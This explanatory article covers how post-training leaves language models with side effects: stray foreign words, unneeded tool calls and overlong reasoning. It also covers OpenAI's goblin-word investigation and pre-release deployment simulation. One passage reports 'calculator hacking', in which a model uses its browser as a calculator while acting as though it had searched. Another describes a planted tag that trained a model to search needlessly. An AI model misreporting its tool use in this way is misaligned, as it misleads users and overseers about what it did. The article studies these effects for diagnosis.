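# Side effects of post-training in language models: unrequested languages, unnecessary tool calls and costly reasoning

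## How post-training works and what it can leave behind

Post-training is all the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. It turns a system that continues documents into one that answers requests, uses tools and works through problems before replying. It can also leave behaviors that nobody asked for, three of which have their own research literature: text in a language the user did not request, calls to tools the task did not need, and reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping.

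In April 2026, ChatGPT users complained that Arabic words were appearing in English replies. *Восстание машин*, a summary of a Daily Mail story in the Russian regional outlet Подмосковье сегодня, mentions an Arabic word in a recipe. One user worked out that the word meant "low" and guessed that the recipe called for low-fat yogurt. If so, the model produced a word with the right meaning in the wrong language. The press reports do not establish a cause.

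Unneeded tool calls are easier to isolate in the laboratory. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to use web search and a Python interpreter, and put a meaningless tag resembling a web-index label before the factual training questions. Afterwards, the model searched the web on 40.1% of grade-school arithmetic problems when the tag preceded them and on 0.9% when it did not. The researchers planted the tag, so the result shows what training can do but is weak evidence of how often this happens in products. Unneeded calls also occur without a tag. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B used a calculator it did not need on 38.2% of arithmetic questions.

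Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, asked a laptop-sized model from Alibaba to draw a circle. At its default setting, the model wrote for several minutes about palettes and compass drawings, then produced an elaborate animation he had not asked for. On other mundane problems it used all 8,192 tokens that his software allowed. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, measured overthinking on elementary tasks such as adding or sorting a list. Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens per question and got 78.9% right. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version with further training in reasoning, averaged 6,781 tokens and got 69.5% right.

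### Tokens, tool calls and reasoning traces

Language models work with tokens, pieces of text that can be as short as one character or as long as a word, and represent each one as a number. The Spanish greeting "Cómo estás" has five tokens, according to OpenAI help pages quoted in *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT*, an article in the Uruguayan newspaper El País.

Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole reply y to a request x is the product of the steps:

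P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes top-p sampling, a common refinement that samples only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999.

Nothing in this loop fixes the language of the reply. The vocabulary includes tokens from many languages, and an English reply stays English because English tokens get nearly all the probability after English text. When an Arabic word gets past a top-p filter, either the model gave it a real share of the probability at that position or something went wrong in the software that serves the model, so a stray word alone isn't evidence about training. In August 2025, a misconfiguration on Anthropic's servers gave high probability to tokens that should have been rare, and some users who wrote in English may have seen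 a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces an episode of gibberish to faulty calculations on certain graphics processors.

A tool call is also sampled text. The developer puts descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, and the model can then write a structured call, which *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) defines as the name of a tool plus arguments that fit its specification. Software around the model detects the call, parses it, executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues writing. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the model searches by writing a query between an opening and a closing tag, and the returned text can be up to 2,048 tokens long. This cycle can repeat many times before the model answers.

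Every round of tool use takes time. In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) gave two agent systems 50 grade-school problems that needed no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. Both systems still used tools, and solving the problems took about ten times as long as with the underlying GPT model alone. In one case, an agent called a code-writing tool after it had already produced the answer.

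Reasoning models produce output in two parts, which *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines as a reasoning process, made up of successive steps, followed by a final answer. Markers separate the first part, called the reasoning trace, from the rest, and many products hide it or return it separately. For example, a user posted a raw reply to a developer forum under the title *Qwen3.5 only output reasoning and no content*. The reply has separate fields for reasoning, tool calls and content. The reasoning field holds a meandering discussion of where the 2020 World Series took place, and the content field is empty.

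A model generates its reasoning trace and its answer in the same sampling loop, and OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, as *Exstill* (2026) notes. The trace is often longer than the answer. In *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025), the older model DeepSeek-R1 used 2,973 tokens for reasoning and 826 for the answer when questions came one at a time. In the cases the paper examines, the model reached the correct answer early and then expressed doubt about it.

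Long reasoning traces can be worth the extra tokens. *Exstill* reports that raising the reasoning effort of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 25 to 100 lifts its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with roughly 2.5 times the output tokens. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after its answer has stopped improving.

All three side effects depend on which tokens the model samples. It may sample a token from another language, sample the tag that opens a tool call, or fail to sample the marker that closes the reasoning trace. Post-training changes the probabilities of these tokens, so it can cause or fix any of the three.

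### The stages of training

Training begins with a **base model**, which learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token. In ordinary text, a question may be followed by an answer, another question or a change of subject. The base model gives each of these some probability, so it may not answer a request.

A base model already has much of what later training stages bring out. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys experiments in which a base model, given enough attempts at a problem, solves about as many problems as the reasoning model trained from it. The survey also cites a contrary result, in which trained models found solutions that the base model did not. Other work in the survey finds internal features for backtracking in base models before any reasoning training. A habit that becomes noticeable after post-training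 may therefore have been present earlier at a low rate.

**Instruction tuning**, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the training on example requests paired with good answers. The model learns to imitate the answers, including features nobody chose deliberately. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the stated limits of one influential dataset of this kind: its writers were not representative of users, and it was almost entirely English. An English answer to an English request fits the rules "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English" equally well, so a model trained only on such pairs has no evidence of which rule to follow.

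Imitation also passes habits from model to model, even when nobody intends it. *Mid-Think* (2026) observes that the traces of DeepSeek and Qwen3 models commonly open with "Okay" or "Alright", and that developers fine-tune new models on large datasets of such traces.

**Preference tuning** trains a model on comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), as *WildTrace* (2026) describes it, each training item contains a request, a preferred answer and a less preferred one, and training raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the other. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model on human rankings, then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

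Either way, the comparison doesn't record why the rater preferred one answer. If the preferred answer is more accurate, twice as long and full of headings, the label is the same whichever of these qualities persuaded the rater, and training can strengthen all of them. DPO also cannot directly correct a fault that never occurs in the stored pairs because, as *Large Language Models* points out, it generates no new answers during training.

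In **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards**, the model attempts tasks whose final result a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model is given no example answers to copy. Yue and colleagues name two rewards typical of DeepSeek-R1 and its many imitators, one for accuracy and one for format. The checker need not assess anything else. Yang and colleagues use a language model to judge correctness and instruct it to ignore the reasoning and intermediate steps.

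That leaves the length of the trace, its language and the number of tool calls unspecified. DeepSeek ran into the language problem early. Hu and colleagues report that reinforcement learning alone produced traces that mixed languages and lacked structure, and that an initial round of supervised fine-tuning fixed both problems. DeepSeek also tried a reward for keeping to one language. Supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning has since become the dominant method for training reasoning models.

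### How GRPO assigns credit

A widely used algorithm for this last stage is group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each task the model generates several complete attempts, called rollouts. The algorithm scores each one and compares it with the average of its own group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

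Training raises the probability of tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. The group's own rewards serve as the baseline, so no second model has to estimate how hard the task was.

Suppose the task is "A box holds 12 pencils. How many pencils are in 7 boxes?" and the reward is 1 for the correct answer, 84, and 0 for anything else. Four invented rollouts might go like this:

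| Rollout | Route | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Multiplies at once | 84 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B | Searches the web, then multiplies | 84 | 1 | +0.58 |
| C | Multiplies, drifts into Chinese, rechecks four times | 84 | 1 | +0.58 |
| D | Multiplies at once, makes a slip | 74 | 0 | −1.73 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, which gives the last column. A, B and C get identical credit, although A took the sensible route. (The original version of GRPO also divides by the length of each rollout, which matters for how long traces grow.)

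A and D both open by multiplying at once. That opening gets +0.58 from A and −1.73 from D, a net push downwards, while the web search in B and the detour in C are both pushed up. The search is pushed up because B's answer was correct, even though the search did nothing to produce that answer.

One group is weak evidence, because in the next one the mistake may occur in a rollout with a search. Over thousands of groups, these accidents roughly cancel out if the habit has no connection with success. They don't cancel out if the habit helps somewhere in the training data. For example, rechecking catches errors on hard problems, and searching helps with obscure facts. The model can then carry the habit over to tasks where it is useless.

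Easy tasks don't remove the habit when the reward depends only on correctness. If all four rollouts answer 84, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. The group then gives the model no training signal for or against the needless search. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which could hold such habits back a little. Yang and colleagues, who used GRPO with eight rollouts per question, set this penalty to zero.

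### The unpriced route

The principle underneath all this is that a reward for the final result puts no price on the route to it, and a habit that accompanies success can be reinforced along with it. The first half follows from the way Yang and colleagues write the expected reward for a question. In simplified form, with "search" and "no search" as the only options, it is

P(correct) = P(search) × P(correct | search) + P(no search) × P(correct | no search)

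If the model is equally likely to be right with or without searching, the objective has the same value whether the model never searches, searches half the time or always searches.

Developers who reward only the final answer assume that this will implicitly guide the behaviour that leads to it. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025) describes this assumption and lists deficient behaviours in search agents, including repeated identical queries, malformed calls that return nothing, and answers from memory to questions that required a search. Rewarding only the final answer can therefore leave a model searching too little as well as too much.

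A useless habit can survive training if the reward neither encourages nor discourages it, but it grows only if it tends to accompany success. The evidence for this is experimental. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that tool calls increased as training on outcome-only rewards continued. In the experiment with the planted tag, searching helped on the factual questions, and the tag was present every time it helped. The model learned both to search and to react to the tag, and the reward could not distinguish between the two.

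However, appearing together in training is not always enough to link two things. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like tags to mathematics problems in the same way, the tags barely changed how often the model called Python on factual questions. Investigators can use the principle to identify habits that a reward does not prevent from growing, but finding out whether a particular habit grew for that reason requires comparing the model before and after the training in question.

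## How to show that post-training caused a behaviour

Suppose a model has an odd habit, and one of the rewards used in its training did nothing to discourage it. The reward is a suspect, but the habit could also come from the base model, the sampling settings or a fault in the servers. An investigator with access to the training run can narrow this down in four steps:

1. Compare checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. Give the checkpoints from before and after each stage the same prompts and sampling settings, and find the stage where the habit becomes more common.
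2. Look in real traffic for the places where the habit clusters, such as one product, one setting or one kind of request.
3. Take rollouts of the same task, some with the habit and some without, and compare the scores that each reward gave them.
4. Remove the suspected reward or data, repeat the stage from the same starting checkpoint, and see whether the habit still appears.

Only retraining without the suspected ingredient tests whether it caused the behaviour. The other steps find correlations, which help to choose what to test because retraining without each ingredient would be too expensive. A jump in the behaviour at one stage doesn't mean that it began there, because it may have been present earlier at a low rate. Two runs of the same recipe also differ somewhat by chance, so a fair test repeats the stage both with and without the ingredient.

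### The goblin habit

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation that did much of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. In November 2025, while OpenAI was checking the model for verbal tics, a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. They found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before the GPT-5.1 launch, and "gremlin" 52% more often.

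These figures compare released products, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of checkpoints. A launch can change the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the mix of users as well as the model. Rates also change between launches. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked various kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 series and found that the median rate varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. Changes to system prompts may account for some of that. A surge of swearing in ChatGPT in August 2026 is similarly hard to attribute. According to Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, it roughly coincided with a new default model for free users, and OpenAI declined to comment. The new model is an obvious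 candidate, but the timing is the only evidence that it was the cause.

OpenAI got further with GPT-5.4, when goblins became more common again. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, and the one called Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The ratio of mention rates is

(66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 26.7 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 78

so goblins were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in the rest. Training need not be the reason. Nerdy's system prompt asked for "playful use of language", which OpenAI accepts as part of the explanation, and people who choose a nerdy personality may simply talk more about fantasy games.

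Comparing rollouts of the same task deals with the second possibility, because the request is identical. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward with no preference would do so in about half of them. OpenAI doesn't report the number of datasets or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. If those datasets were independent, a reward with no preference would favour the outputs with those words in 16 or more of the 21 about 1.3% of the time.

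Even a slight preference can matter. OpenAI doesn't name its training algorithm, but GRPO, for example, subtracts the group's mean score from each rollout's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight equally good rollouts mention goblins and score 0.8, while the other six score 0.7, the goblin rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the scores were 0.701 and 0.700. In practice, other differences between rollouts would usually outweigh such a small gap in any one group, but a consistent preference adds up over thousands of groups.

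The reward may have favoured playful writing in general, and playful writing happened to contain goblins. An investigator could check by replacing "goblin" with a duller noun in finished rollouts and scoring them again, but OpenAI reports no such test. The result would affect the remedy, because a reward for playfulness in general could produce a different tic after the goblin references were removed. A later search of GPT-5.5's training data found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

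The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The same weights produce the text under every prompt, so training that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others. The increase was less even across personalities in released products. PC Gamer took figures from OpenAI's charts showing that mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 3,881% under Nerdy, 737% under a personality called Quirky and 265% under Friendly, and fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two models in everyday use, so they don't contradict the training result, but they suggest that the prompt still had a large effect on how much the habit spread.

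OpenAI also describes a feedback loop that comes from training on the model's own outputs. Training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded outputs mention goblins, so goblins become more common in rollouts. Developers then use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the word more likely still. Removing the reward would not by itself break this loop, because fine-tuning on the old examples would still reinforce the habit. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

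OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had begun before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality, so the Nerdy prompt cannot be the whole explanation. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to reduce these mentions, but the instruction leaves the trained tendency in place.

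OpenAI has not published a result from retraining. Goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking in mid-March because the Nerdy prompt was gone, not because of any change to the weights. The reward audit and the habit's spread during training are strong evidence that the Nerdy reward caused it. It is harder to say how much of GPT-5.5's share came from reused data. OpenAI changed the reward and the data together, so even a successor that never mentioned goblins would not show how much each change contributed. Measuring that would take separate training runs, one with only the reward removed and one with only the data filtered.

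### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex. A rarer or less striking habit could easily go unnoticed until after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed deployment simulation, a way to estimate in advance how often such habits will occur after release.

The researchers take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They have the new model reply to each message, given the conversation up to that point. An automated audit searches the replies for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Language models with fixed grading instructions then count the known kinds, and the resulting rates serve as predictions for the released model. After release, the same graders count the same kinds of misbehaviour in real traffic.

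The method also works for comparing checkpoints, because the conversations stay the same while the model changes. Williams and colleagues compared only finished models, but a developer could replay the same conversations with the checkpoint from each stage of post-training.

The researchers tested the simulation method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5-series models and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to false claims about tool use. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before and cover only disallowed content, such as harassment or extremism. In 13 cases, a kind of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%), about the same as chance. Across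 all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of about 84% of changes of at least that size.

Across 60 predictions, the predicted rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate well. Going by the rates that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, the simulation's correlation is about 0.88, and a forecast that simply repeats the rates of GPT-5.2 gets about 0.87. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat this simpler forecast, and the test did not support it (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on the rates that had changed, which matter most when looking for the cause of a new behaviour. Of the 11 rates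 that moved by a factor of at least 1.5, it came closer than the simpler forecast on 8.

The method misses very rare behaviours. Williams and colleagues calculated that, with about 700,000 conversations, their audit could reliably detect a new misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 3 of every 100,000 replies, even assuming that the audit catches everything that appears ten times.

Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Their simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find out why, they had GPT-5.4 replay conversations from its own deployment. Because the model and the source of the conversations now matched real use, any remaining gap had to come from the replay environment.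 Most of the largest errors did come from it, and with a perfect environment the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They mainly blame sampling software that differed from the production version, which they say they have since fixed.

Tool use is harder to replay. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, websites and services, and these have changed by the time of the replay. Restoring them all is often impractical, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict.

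Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tool results, using a sample of about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulating model had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick the simulated one 50% of the time.

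That makes the fake results look convincing, but it doesn't show that the predicted rates of misbehaviour are right. The record of the original session also helps least when the new model takes a different path, as a model with a new habit of making unnecessary tool calls does.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of the simulation on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations per model, it correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons.

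### Rival causes

A behaviour that comes from the base model should appear before any post-training. One way to check is by cutting off a finished reply just before the behaviour appears and comparing the probability that the base model and each later checkpoint assign to the next token. This is a better test than asking the base model the same questions, which it may not answer at all. Some base models already switch into other languages, so a stray foreign word in an assistant's reply may not come from post-training.

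Sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the software draws a token, can make a rare habit look common. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose an English word has a probability of 99.9% and its Arabic equivalent 0.1%. At temperature 2 the Arabic word rises to about 3%, and at 0.5 it falls to about one in a million. A top-p filter set at 0.99 would exclude the Arabic word at temperature 1 but allow it at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so a habit that still appears doesn't depend on random sampling.

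That last test is valid only if the servers work properly. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software for TPUs, Google's AI chips, sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0.

Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 also shows how to recognise a serving fault. On August 25, a change to the configuration of the company's TPU servers began putting Thai and Chinese characters into English answers. The error affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. Customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms did not get the stray characters. The fault was confined to some servers and ended when the change was undone, so the model's weights did not cause it. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problems of those weeks, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Anthropic has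 since added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

OpenAI has had a similar fault. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by the Codex team, attributes replies that changed language mid-sentence to a bug in constrained sampling, a technique that forces output into a required format. The bug produced token sequences that were unusual for the model and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. In one example, the model explains in English what a function does, then switches to Korean and gives sensible advice on what to change if the user removes it.

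We can't reliably tell a server fault from an effect of training by checking whether the foreign words fit the answer. Anthropic's Thai greeting had nothing to do with the answer around it, but in the Korean case a software bug was followed by fluent, relevant Korean. The bug put the model in an unfamiliar position, and what the model had learned presumably determined how it continued.

### Arabic words in English replies

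The ChatGPT reports of spring 2026 are harder to explain. They began around March 24, according to AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Users Report Random Arabic Words Appearing in English Responses*, and the problem was intermittent. El País also lists Hebrew, Hindi, Chinese and Russian, and quotes a user who saw the problem twice on a phone and once on a computer. Mustoe (2026), in *ChatGPT Bugs 2026*, links the problem to GPT-5.4 and describes code comments in which the Arabic word for "inside" replaced the English one. The Arabic word had the intended meaning, as did the Arabic word for "low" in the recipe.

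The explanations in the press were speculation. *مستخدمون يرصدون إدراج كلمات عربية في محادثات إنكليزية عبر ChatGPT*, from the Syrian state news agency SANA, cites unnamed specialists who suggested that a foreign word may appear when it is more efficient to process. Подмосковье сегодня, citing the Daily Mail, similarly reports that the system chooses a more "convenient" token that needs less computation. But producing an Arabic token takes as much computation as producing an English one, so the sampling loop does not favour either for that reason. Training that rewarded brevity could in principle favour words that take fewer tokens, but the English words "low" and "inside" are usually one token each already.

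Mustoe's "leading theory" is that Arabic tokens and certain English ones have similar internal representations. Multilingual models tend to represent translations of a word in similar ways, so this could explain why the substitute had the right meaning, but not why the substitutions started in March 2026. AI Productivity suggested that an update had damaged token sampling, which is plausible given the earlier faults at both companies, but it offered no evidence. El País called the problem a programming fault and also discussed hallucination. It also reported ChatGPT's own explanation, that the words had slipped in by mistake, but this isn't evidence either, because ChatGPT can't inspect the servers it runs on.

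OpenAI does not appear to have published a cause. Mustoe wrote that the company had acknowledged the problem without explaining it, but cited a GitHub issue rather than a statement from OpenAI. In October, Pinheiro was still describing unexpected Chinese gambling phrases in ChatGPT and programming tools in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT* (2026), and wrote that the findings did not establish a common cause.

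The dates are only weak evidence of the cause. In a developer-forum thread, *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, a user reported a similar problem with GPT-5.3-Codex in February, so stray foreign text in OpenAI's products is older than GPT-5.4. However, that thread also concerns failed tool calls and may describe a different fault. GPT-5.4 Thinking came out in early March, nearly three weeks before the first reports of Arabic. The delay could mean that a later software change caused the problem, or that users took a while to share what they had seen.

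OpenAI could use its logs to determine whether post-training caused the behaviour. Engineers would take an affected reply, cut it off just before the Arabic word, and run the same weights on servers they trust to measure how probable the word was. They would then repeat the test on earlier checkpoints.

| Suspected cause | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Serving fault | The word has almost no probability on trusted servers, and affected replies cluster on certain hardware or begin with a software change |
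| Sampling settings | The word has a small but real probability, and it appears more often at higher temperatures |
| Base model | The base model gives the word a similar probability after the same text |
| Post-training | The probability jumps between two checkpoints, and the jump disappears when developers repeat that stage without the suspected reward or data |

The Codex bug changed the sequence of tokens that the model was continuing, so replaying that exact sequence could produce Korean even on a healthy server. Engineers should run each case twice, once with the logged tokens and once with the same text tokenized again. If the foreign word is likely only after the logged tokens, the fault lies in the software that handled them.

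People outside OpenAI can't see the logs, but they could send the same prompts many times, with and without an instruction to answer only in English, and count how often Arabic appears. Mustoe recommends that instruction as a remedy but writes later in the same article that it will not fix the problem, so a count would be more useful. The instruction works by changing the model's probabilities, so if it made the Arabic much rarer, a server inserting tokens regardless of those probabilities would be an unlikely cause.

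## How to measure unrequested languages in answers

Measuring language leakage, which most research papers call language confusion, requires a rule for which language each answer should be in and a detector for answers that break it. An Arabic word in an English recipe is plainly an error, and an outsider can count how often ChatGPT makes it. Other cases are less obvious. A Japanese answer may properly contain "AI", and a Korean user who pastes in an English email may want a reply in either language.

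### Which language the user expected

Answers are easiest to check when the prompt names the language ("Reply in Turkish"). A prompt entirely in Turkish implies a Turkish answer. When a prompt mixes languages, the model usually has to infer which language the user wants, because few users name it. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 335 WildChat conversations that mix Korean and English and found that the user had named the output language in only 45.

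Oh and colleagues built a test from prompts that mix two languages. The simple prompts use the grammar of one language and a few nouns from the other. "What is the reason for doing a 워밍업 세트 before the main 운동?" is an English question with the Korean for "warm-up set" and "exercise", so the answer should be in English. The complex prompts give an instruction in one language about a text in the other. Users want an explanation or a summary in the language of the instruction, but an edit or a continuation in the language of the text.

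Three native speakers of English and three of Korean checked these expectations by imagining that they had written the prompts. The researchers kept only prompts on which at least two annotators agreed, which left 537 simple and 1,110 complex ones. For over 90% of these prompts, at least two annotators would have found a reply in the wrong language annoying enough that they would specify the language next time or reject the reply.

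A program identified the language of each sentence and used the majority language, so a few borrowed terms did not affect the score. In editing tasks, a model may properly write "Here is the revised draft:" in one language and the draft in another, so GPT-4o separated the two parts. A manual check of 652 cases found five mistakes.

The five models answered in the expected language on 60.9% to 85.8% of the simple prompts and 57.9% to 68.0% of the complex ones. When the prompt named the language, all five came close to 100%, so they could write the language but didn't infer that the user wanted it.

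The averages don't show how strongly the models favor Korean. Oh and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 always answered in Korean when the grammar was Korean. When the grammar was English with Korean nouns, Gemini answered in English 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4%. A program that always replied in Korean would pass 52% of the simple prompts (279 of 537), so an overall score in the low sixties is unimpressive.

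The models seem to have relied on superficial cues. They answered in English more often when the prompt had more Latin letters, and tended to use the language of the prompt's last word. Telling them to choose a language before answering did not reliably help. Their answers matched the chosen language in over 92% of cases, so the errors usually came from choosing the wrong language. A system prompt that stated the rule raised Gemini's score on English questions with Korean nouns from 21.7% to 96.5%, but lowered Qwen 2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%.

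GPT-5.1 did even worse on English questions with Chinese nouns, answering only 8.8% of them in English. However, no annotators confirmed that people would expect English answers to these questions. GPT-4o wrote the mixed prompts, which may differ from what bilingual people type, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often real users get the wrong language.

The study also counted stray characters from other scripts, mostly Russian and Japanese, in answers to the Korean questions. In the open OLMo 3 family, they appeared in 0.24% of answers from the base model, 7.77% after preference tuning and 10.25% after further reinforcement learning. One answer spelled "colonialism" partly in Cyrillic and partly in Korean letters.

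### The Language Confusion Benchmark

Most published scores come from prompts that don't mix languages. The standard test is the Language Confusion Benchmark, which researchers at the AI company Cohere introduced in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024). It covers 15 languages, of which nine use the Latin alphabet (English, French, German, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese) and six use other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian).

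Its 2,600 monolingual prompts are written in the target language, which implies that the answer should be in that language too. The 4,500 cross-lingual prompts are in English and ask for an answer in one of the other 14 languages. This request may be a separate instruction at the start or end of the prompt ("Respond in French") or part of the task ("Generate an essay in Korean").

Marchisio and colleagues distinguish failures of three sizes:

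- The whole response is in the wrong language. Llama 3 answered a Japanese request for an article about rowing with an English article.
- A line is wrong. Mixtral began to explain the uses of cooking oil in Chinese and drifted into German.
- A word is wrong. Command R, a Cohere model, put "would" in the middle of a Korean sentence.

A program finds lines in the wrong language by running fastText, an open-source language identifier, on each line of the answer. An answer entirely in the wrong language also fails this check, so it has no separate score. The check for stray words depends on the script. In Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Chinese answers, the program looks for English dictionary words. In answers in languages that use the Latin alphabet, it looks for characters from outside that alphabet.

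The benchmark has three scores:

line-level pass rate (LPR) = answers with no wrong line ÷ all answers

word-level pass rate (WPR) = answers with no wrong line and no stray word ÷ answers with no wrong line

language confusion pass rate (LCPR) = 2 × LPR × WPR ÷ (LPR + WPR)

Suppose a model answers 100 Arabic prompts as follows:

| Invented answers | Number | Line check | Word check |
|---|---|---|---|
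| Entirely in English | 10 | Fail | Left out |
| Arabic with one English paragraph | 6 | Fail | Left out |
| Arabic with one stray English word | 5 | Pass | Fail |
| Entirely in Arabic | 79 | Pass | Pass |

The LPR is 84 ÷ 100 = 84%, the WPR is 79 ÷ 84 = 94.0%, and the LCPR is 88.7%. But only 79 of the 100 answers are free of errors. Multiplying the LPR by the WPR gives the chance of an error-free answer, which the LCPR can overstate because it is never lower than that product.

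The WPR can be misleading on its own. If a model answers 99 of 100 Arabic prompts in English and the last one entirely in Arabic, its WPR is 100% but its LPR is only 1%. The benchmark therefore combines the two into the LCPR, which is 2% in this example. Llama 2 70B came close to this case, with an average WPR of 97.9% on monolingual prompts even though all its answers to Korean prompts failed the line check.

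*TLPO* (Choo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses WPR differently, for the share of all words that pass. If the 84 answers in the example have 50 words each, five stray words give a WPR of 99.9% by this definition and 94.0% by the benchmark's. Choo and colleagues tested four small open models on the benchmark's cross-lingual prompts in Chinese, Arabic, Korean and Japanese. On average 99.87% of words passed, but only 93.66% of responses were free of errors.

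### Where automatic detection goes wrong

Language identifiers are unreliable on short text, so the benchmark applies fastText only to lines of more than four words. An English heading such as "Key benefits" in a Spanish answer passes both checks because it is too short for fastText and contains no foreign characters.

Names and code cause false alarms. Marchisio and colleagues dropped capitalised entries, which are often names or acronyms, from their list of English words. They also removed prompts that ask for code, equations, HTML, lists or very short answers, and many questions about American brands and places. These exclusions make the scores more reliable but narrow what they cover. For example, the benchmark can't detect faults like the Arabic words that ChatGPT users reported in code comments in spring 2026.

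Loanwords are harder to score because they are often correct. English technical terms are normal in many languages, so Choo and colleagues scored the same four models under two rules. On the cross-lingual prompts, 93.66% of responses passed when English words didn't count as errors, and 43.88% passed when they did. Neither figure is the true rate of leakage, because the strict rule counts "Python" in a Korean answer as an error and the lenient rule misses needless switches into English.

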